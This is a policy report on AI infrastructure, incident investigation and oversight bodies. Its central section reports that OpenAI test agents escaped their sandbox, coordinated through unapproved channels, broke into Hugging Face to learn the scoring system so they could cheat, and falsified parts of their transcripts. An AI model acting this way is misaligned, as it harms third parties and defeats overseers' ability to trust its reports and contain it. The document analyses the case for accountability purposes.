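Anthropic now sees the bottleneck as reporting flaws, verifying them and installing fixes, rather than finding them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

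A water treatment plant may have to stop a process to install a software update, and a hospital cannot restart a ventilator while a patient is using it. The update itself may also be faulty. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airports around the world, though no attacker was involved.

AI-written fixes need the same caution, because a fix that closes a security hole can also change how a machine behaves. A sensible operator would test each fix on spare equipment, keep the old version ready to restore, and install the new one on a few machines before the rest. In the meantime, it can cut vulnerable machines off from other networks. Large utilities have the staff and spare equipment for this, but small ones mostly depend on the manufacturer, which may take months to approve a fix for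 an old model or may have gone out of business.

Delaying updates is also increasingly risky. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it corrects, and an open-weight model has already been used to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users installed them. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited with AI this autumn. An operator two years behind on updates would benefit more from an engineer who can install them than from a scan that finds another 200 flaws.

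Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a mistake by an operator's agent may cut off a town's electricity, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually just try again.

Public testing facilities could help most by testing fixes before operators install them. A national laboratory could keep working examples of the most widely used pumps, controllers and hospital devices, try each new fix on them and publish any problems it found. Thousands of small operators could then rely on one careful test instead of risking an untested fix on their own equipment. The laboratory would need equipment and technical documents from manufacturers, and a government that regulates those manufacturers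 could make supplying them a condition of sale.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred the company from letting foreign nationals use them, including its own employees, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

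The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of Glasswing's members, including those abroad.

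Security teams lost some of their best tools with no notice. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, complained in a letter that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). But the episode is weak evidence that essential services already need a public reserve. Both suspended models had been out for only three days, so few operators can have come to depend on them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers could also turn to OpenAI or Google.

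The order suggests what could happen later. By 2028 a hospital might use one company's model to sort urgent referrals, or a grid operator might use one to predict demand. An operator that used AI only to search for flaws could suspend that work for 19 days, but an emergency department would need its model back within minutes. The order also showed that a foreign customer may have to wait longer than an American one, even if it runs an essential service.

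### What a public reserve would need

Only a reserve outside US government control would have protected a foreign operator in June. A copy of Mythos 5 on a British public computer would not have qualified, because the order required a licence to transfer the model abroad and barred foreigners from using it. An open-weight model that the operator had already downloaded would have kept running. *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (Futurum Group, 2026) presents the episode as support for open-weight models and for computing infrastructure in the customer's own region.

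Open-weight models may be good enough for much of this work. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no special danger, but the result suggests that the ban left defenders with usable substitutes for routine tasks. A reserve model only needs to handle the tasks that an operator can't interrupt, even if it is weaker than the newest model.

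Research computers are not ready to take over such a job. Isambard-AI could run about 70 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only if it did nothing else. UKRI can already pause research projects in an emergency, which would free the machine quickly. But shared research machines stop for maintenance, and a hospital would need a service that runs day and night. The hospital would also have to connect its software to the reserve model in advance and check the model's answers, because models can respond differently to the same instructions. Regular drills would show whether the switch to the reserve model worked.

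A cheaper option is to require operators of essential services to keep a contract with a second private supplier. This would have been enough in June, but it would fail if the US government restricted several companies at once. That is a realistic worry, since OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. A public reserve adds fairly little for an American hospital with two commercial contracts, but it offers a British or German hospital some protection from decisions made in Washington.

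### A shared system as a target

A reserve that served every hospital and power company in a country would be an attractive target. If it also stored the results of security checks, an intruder could steal a list of the country's unrepaired weaknesses. A faulty update could affect every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Public facilities can also cause harm by accident. According to OpenAI, agents went beyond AISI's simulated networks in 19 events this summer, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

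The objection is strongest against a public system that replaces private ones. If operators keep their usual supplier and use the public system only as a backup, both have to fail before the service stops. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

The failures are unlikely to be completely unrelated. If a tenth of each system's downtime came from a cause that affected both, they would be down together for about nine and a half hours a year, more than ten times as long as if their failures were unrelated. The shared cause could be a power cut, a flaw in Nvidia's software or an attack on code that both use. Wilkinson mentions a near miss at OpenAI, when attackers infected a popular open-source library that a public system might well use too. Buying different chips and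 software for the reserve would therefore improve reliability more than making it larger. The UK has made a start by using both Nvidia and Intel chips in its public computers.

The government could also spread the reserve over several sites, under separate managers, and install updates at one site before the others. If it used an open-weight model, it would not have to keep the weights secret, unlike a facility holding a company's model. It would still have to stop anyone from altering the weights, and protect the patient records or network plans that operators sent. Operators could reduce the risk to their data by running a small model on their own premises for the most sensitive work. After a security check, the government could return the findings to the operator and delete the central copy.

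The most effective precaution is to limit what the shared model can do. If it only advises a control room, staff can ignore bad advice. If it can open valves or disconnect power lines, an intruder who takes it over can do the same in every plant that uses it. Siemens Energy, a supplier to the industry, says in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that utilities can take months to recover from an attack. Operators therefore still need staff who can run the plant by hand and who practise with both the private and the public system switched off.

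## Establishing responsibility for dangerous or illegal uses

When an AI system does serious harm, somebody has to notice it, save the records, and work out which model was involved and who was running it. Investigators may then try to reproduce the behaviour, and a court or regulator decides who breached which duty. Public laboratories and computers can help with the technical parts. But the records are usually on a company's machines, and investigators need the company's consent or a legal order to get them.

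In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Published accounts of the case cover most of these stages.

### Noticing the attack and tracing it

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face noticed that OpenAI's agents had broken in and shut them out without knowing whose they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

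Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission |
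| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff on call let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruders did, but OpenAI's records showed where they came from. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, the FBI would have had to trace the attack through the accounts the agents had used on outside services, and get legal orders for those services' records.

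A public laboratory can sometimes help to identify which model wrote a text. If it can run two candidate models, it can compare how likely each was to produce the text. If each token is 1.1 times as likely under model A as under model B, a 100-token text is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely under A. However, the laboratory may not know the prompt, somebody may have fine-tuned the model, or a third model that the laboratory didn't test may have produced the text. For a closed model, the company would have to supply the probabilities. Even a firm match would not identify the person who used the model.

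Establishing who is responsible for a dangerous or illegal use of AI usually requires account records. In Florida, prosecutors reviewed the conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state then opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears responsibility (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). If the gunman had used an open-weight model on his own computer, OpenAI would have had no conversations to hand over, and the police would have needed the computer itself.

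### Preserving the evidence

On 19 July, some agents gained administrator access to the system that stored the agents' messages. OpenAI copied the messages the next day, so those agents could have altered them first. The outside researchers who later examined the copy thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. The cases they found were obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

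A public body could make later tampering easier to detect by storing a hash of the records, of the same kind that can identify a model's weights. If OpenAI had deposited a hash on 20 July, investigators in August could have confirmed that their files matched the ones from that day. They would still not have known whether the files were accurate and complete when OpenAI copied them.

A company also needs a reason to keep its records. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 24 August Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant documents. If any no longer exist, the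 company must identify who destroyed them, when and why. A public laboratory cannot impose these duties on a company.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

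OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the material came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

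OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

They established that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat without failing. They had been told to use only one specified flaw for each task, and they recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment.

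To check how complete their data were, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one. They estimated that the data covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. This is strong evidence of what the agents did that week.

It contains little about how well OpenAI had managed the risk, because the company and the researchers had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They had also agreed not to cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers did not examine the warning signs in May or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

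METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to make so much public. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, disputed its independence, objecting that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

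METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### A second opinion from a public machine

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of the material. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

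A public computer could have run a different company's open-weight model over the same transcripts, and the researchers could have looked closely wherever the two analyses differed. The open-weight model might have made more mistakes, but they would probably have been different ones. Using it would also have avoided interference from OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which disrupted the analysis at first until the company turned them off. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, $400,000 would pay for about 267,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the largest grant on Isambard-AI.

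OpenAI would still have had to agree, or be ordered by a court, to let the transcripts leave its offices. The public machine would also have needed good security, since the transcripts describe how to carry out the attack.

### Reproducing the behaviour

The researchers could not question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted access to it, and said its own staff could not use it for research either. This was a sensible precaution that preserved the model as evidence, but it also prevented anyone outside the company from testing the explanations for what had happened.

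One explanation is that the model tried to break out because some of its tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the specified flaw, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. A laboratory with the model could give it possible and impossible tasks in otherwise identical conditions and compare how often it tried to break out. If nearly all the attempts came from impossible tasks, OpenAI might have prevented the attack by removing those tasks. If the model tried to break out just as often on tasks it could solve, the fault would more likely be in its training or its confinement.

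OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents, and they had worked together, so running one at a time would not be enough. A public laboratory would need to run a large group on a sealed network, with simulated outside companies for them to attack. AISI's cyber ranges could be a starting point.

The laboratory would need the weights as well, and it is unclear who could demand them. The European Commission's power to inspect models probably does not cover this one, because OpenAI had kept it for internal research. Alabama has subpoenaed "all materials" relating to the model, which may include the weights. Even a perfect reproduction would only show how the model tends to behave. To find out what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, investigators would need the company's messages and testimony from the people involved.

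### Deciding who failed in which duty

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state carrying out the same intrusion would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But the main offences in that law require intent, and no published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

A civil claim for negligence would not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused it a loss. The June alarm would be important evidence, since staff saw it and let the test continue. So would OpenAI's finding, reported by Axios, that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. To show a loss, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's statement that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and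 downloaded four private collections of code.

Most of this comes from OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it. Forlini noted that the report left out the exact instructions staff had given the agents.

Alabama's subpoena asks about much of what METR's agreement left out.

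| Question | METR and Redwood | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and why? | The main subject | All documents on the breach and the tests that led to it |
| Which OpenAI staff were involved? | Not covered | The name of everyone involved |
| What safeguards were in place? | Described in part; effectiveness excluded | A detailed description, with documents |
| When did OpenAI find out? | Not covered | All material on the discovery |
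| Who suffered a loss? | Extent of the breach excluded | Documents that establish all damage and loss |
| Has this happened before? | Excluded | All documents on other unauthorised access by its models |

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" when it announced the subpoena. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published that report two days later.

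The subpoena's legal basis is narrower than its questions. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena rests on a single state law against deceptive business practices. A company can run a careless experiment without deceiving its customers, so Alabama could find serious failures and still have a weak case.

The subpoena also demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of its tests. Investigators would want to speak to these people, but OpenAI would have to compile the list, and employees who expect to be named on a future list may not raise concerns. California forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against staff who report certain serious dangers. Investigators could protect staff better by inviting them to come forward confidentially.

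California followed with its own subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, has issued one too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). State attorneys general can compel answers, but Arnold and Llerena say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

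One proposal is for Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and the law would keep some of their information confidential. The transportation board has its own laboratory for reading flight recorders. An AI equivalent would need secure computers to run the models and search the logs, and a public facility could provide them. Without the power to demand evidence, investigators would depend, much as METR does, on what companies agreed to share.

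### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

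| Kind of incident | Does the July breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing on this scale reported |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
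| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The breach clearly falls outside the first three kinds of reportable incident, but whether it falls under the fourth is less clear. The fourth kind excludes tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, and KQED takes that exclusion to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym tests hacking, and nobody designed it to make agents deceive OpenAI.

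METR's report, published after the hearing, describes agents that tried to fool the scoring system and falsify their own records. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A lawyer for OpenAI could also argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The company has a reasonable defence for not filing a report, but the question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests.

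A report would have given the state very little information anyway. It has to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, two weeks after it told the public on 21 July. California also exempts these reports from its public records law. A lower reporting threshold would have been more useful in May or June, when a report of agents reaching the internet might have led someone outside the company to ask questions.

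State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53. A proposal in Congress, described in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require AI companies to report incidents to the federal government.

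The EU's threshold is high too. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that only the last of these categories could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach.

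### Testing for illegal images

Investigators sometimes risk breaking the law by testing an AI system. To find out whether an image tool can produce child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to create some, and creating or possessing it is a crime in the UK even if it is computer-generated. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers could be criminally liable even when they were testing their own safeguards.

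The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a further offence and prepares a way around the problem. The offence bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or service designed for creating such images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In August 2026, the official copy of the act still listed the offence as not yet in force. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

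The new offence would not normally cover an ordinary image tool, but the old offences would still cover any illegal images it produced during a test. An auditor who fine-tuned a model to find out how much abuse material it could produce might also commit the new offence.

The act contains defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator, Ofcom, and those who assist it in its online safety work. A university that tested a model for Ofcom could therefore have a defence to the new offence, but it might not if it ran the same test on its own initiative, even on a publicly owned computer.

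The act lets ministers authorise other testers through regulations. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the Technology Secretary and Home Secretary can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. This power originally covered only tests to investigate image generators designed for abuse. The government later widened it so that regulations could give authorised testers a defence to other relevant offences. According to a minister's letter to the opposition, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), it also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

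Anyone who wants to rely on the testing defence should therefore check that regulations are in force and that they cover both the organisation and the test. The university group that planned to test an image tool on photographs of adult volunteers chose a safer design, since the volunteers can consent. It would need authorisation to extend the test to children.

A public facility could be a good place for authorised tests. It could keep the images on isolated machines, give only a few trained staff access to them, delete them afterwards and publish only how often each tool had failed. Other researchers could propose tests without handling the material, which would spare them legal risk and the distress of viewing it.

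Investigators can check training data for known child sexual abuse material without creating new images. David Thiel searched the LAION-5B image list using services that compare images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and a Canadian child protection centre helped to verify the matches. This method cannot establish whether a model will produce new abuse material.

### Protection for testers elsewhere

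US federal law is much stricter about abuse images. Its main defence to a possession charge covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, so it does not help a laboratory that needs to run thousands of tests.

Testers who look for security flaws have better protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only the search for security flaws, so it might not protect a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias. Portugal went further in 2025 by adding an exemption to its cybercrime law for security researchers who report what they find and do no more than the work requires.

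US researchers also asked the Copyright Office for permission to get around technical locks when they test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought the main obstacles were the companies' terms of use and their power to close accounts, which copyright law does not control.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts, and suggests that they let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies. A public computing programme could make these decisions well, because it already reviews projects and knows who runs them. But its approval would not bind a company that had made no such promise, and could not excuse a crime.

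### Misuse of public computers

People can misuse public computers as well. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing time to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The universities cut off access, and the foundation suspended the researcher from all federal funding.

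Academic computing centres normally give accounts only to named people on an approved project, whose leader vouches for them. Users accept terms that forbid illegal activity and unapproved work. These checks discourage misuse because users act under their own names, but they fail if someone steals an account. In May 2020, intruders with stolen login details got into several European supercomputers. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then the UK's national research computer, out of service for more than a week and made every user replace their passwords and security keys.

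The software that schedules work on a supercomputer normally records which account ran each job, when it started and finished, and how many processors it used. An investigator could use these records to find out who was training a model on a given night, but not what the model was learning. A criminal who trains away a model's refusals and an auditor who does the same to test it might use the same program for the same number of hours. The approved project plan helps to distinguish them, because an auditor will have described the work beforehand, whereas someone approved to study plasma physics would have no reason to do it.

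If the centre suspects misuse, it can stop the job and suspend the account at once. A mistaken suspension could end an audit if the auditor has a week to test a model before release. The centre should therefore save the files, tell the user why it has acted and have someone outside the security team review the decision within a day or two.

### How much to record, and for how long

A centre that offers a ready-made AI model could save every question and answer. This would make it much easier to investigate a user who had asked for help with a weapon. The records would also contain patients' details, unpublished research, journalists' sources and auditors' secret test questions, which an intruder could steal.

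Public ownership also creates a risk that auditors' records could be disclosed, because many public bodies have to release documents on request under freedom of information laws. A company under audit might use such a law to ask what a university had been testing on its model. California protected companies' incident reports from such requests, and auditors' records would need similar protection.

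The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how long records need to be kept. The first warning signs came a month before the alarm of 27 June. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about 38 days after the alarm, and Alabama's subpoena came 58 days after it. A centre that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of the alarm before the letter or the subpoena arrived, unless its staff had already seen a reason to keep them.

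A reasonable compromise would be for the centre to keep the basic record of each job for a year and delete the contents of conversations after a few weeks, unless it had received a specific legal demand or was investigating an incident. It could encrypt the contents and give an independent body one of the two keys needed to read them, so that its own staff could not browse users' work. Deleting the contents would destroy some evidence, particularly of crimes discovered months later. But if auditors and journalists expected the government to read everything they typed, many would go back to renting computers from the companies they wanted to investigate.

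## Who should run the infrastructure, and who checks the government

Auditors can make full use of a public computer only if they trust the people who run it. A ministry that pays for the computer may also own shares in AI companies, and a university that hosts it may depend on that ministry for grants. Either could have reason to prefer that a damaging test not be run.

### Promoting and testing AI in the UK

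Until July 2026, one UK ministry both promoted AI companies and tested their models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) contained AISI, which did the testing, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. DSIT gave each its own share of time on the same public supercomputers. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), and the Sovereign AI Unit moved to the business department (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026).

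This only partly separated the two bodies. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, serves both departments. AISI also has a new conflict of interest, because its own department, the Cabinet Office, is in charge of getting civil servants to use AI. Finding a serious fault in a model that thousands of civil servants relied on would embarrass that department.

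Some people have held roles both in shaping AI policy and in scrutinising it. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become AISI's vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce, whose job includes using AI to increase growth. This gives AISI a quick way to warn the prime minister. It also means that someone who advises on AI policy helps to lead the body that might find fault with it.

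Members of Parliament have objected to a more direct conflict. Anthropic gave a global lobbying job to Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Clifford planned to remain ARIA's chair. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person sit out certain decisions.

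The government has a financial interest too. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) describes a fund of around £500 million that buys shares in AI companies, gives them public computing time and helps them win government contracts. Each company can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about twice what outside auditors would get if the UK reserved 1% of the machine for them.

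Demand from companies is also growing. Sovereign AI reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. An official who gives computing time to an auditor therefore has less to give to companies in which the state owns shares, and the audit might reduce the value of those shares.

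There is no published evidence that any of this has changed a test result. In August 2026, AISI reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models, even though the government had a partnership with the company. But outsiders would not know if officials had quietly dropped a test, so AISI's good record is only partly reassuring.

### Five designs

The table compares five ways to organise public testing. The entries for an independent agency are based on one like the UK's National Audit Office, which checks government spending.

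| Design | Who owns the machines | Who allocates time | Who runs tests | Who may publish | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit, such as AISI | The state, or a university it funds | The unit, for its own share | Government staff | The unit, if ministers and its agreements with companies allow | Ministers can replace the unit's head |
| University consortium, such as Empire AI | The consortium or a host university | The members | Academics | The academics | The consortium's board can replace its director |
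| Independent agency | The agency | The agency | Its own staff | The agency | Parliament can remove its head |
| Licensed private auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act | The auditors, or a company that rents to them | The auditors | Their own staff | The auditors, within their contract and licence | The client can change auditor; the licensing body can withdraw the licence |
| Multinational body, such as CERN | The organisation | Committees of experts | Its staff and visiting researchers | The researchers | A large majority of member states can remove its head |

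A ministry unit can work with classified material and the intelligence services, but ministers can change its job without a vote in Parliament. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech, so a group that wanted to test chatbots for political censorship would have needed help from another body. At the European Commission, the directorate that enforces the AI Act also runs programmes to promote European AI.

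Academics are usually free to publish, so a university consortium is a better home for research that might embarrass a minister. But it depends on government funding. The University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, argues in *UK Sovereign AI* that when a country rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". It may be right, but it stands to gain from more spending on British machines, and would take a risk by criticising the ministers who approve that spending.

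An independent agency has the strongest protection from ministers. The head of the National Audit Office, for example, serves a single ten-year term, and ministers cannot remove them without the agreement of both Houses of Parliament. American experience with nuclear power also supports independence. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and regulated their safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that promotion had weakened its safety work. But legal protection can fail, as it did in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the grounds that the law required.

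Private auditors do not report to ministers, but the company under audit usually pays them and can hire a more lenient firm the next year if it dislikes their report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies.

They would have a nonprofit inspect the auditors and give it the power to withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Their model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Even that board has had trouble with staff leaving for the firms it inspects. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved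 had joined KPMG from the board.

### CERN and Airbus for AI

A laboratory that belongs to many countries is harder for any one of them to control. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. Its founding convention requires it to make its results public and forbids work for military purposes. Two-thirds of the member states must agree to appoint or dismiss its director-general.

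Tan and colleagues mention several proposals for a "CERN for AI", including one from CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories. Countries would pool their money for research that few of them could afford alone. Tan and others propose an "Airbus for AI", which would link many national bodies, each run as a public utility. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German aircraft makers that divided the work of building each plane.

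A CERN or an Airbus for AI would probably build AI systems, so it should not be the only body to test them. The French, German and Spanish governments own part of Airbus, but a separate EU agency certifies its aircraft. Without a similar arrangement, a CERN for AI would have DSIT's old conflict of interest on a larger scale. An Airbus for AI might make it easier to separate building from testing, because the German body could test what the French one had built.

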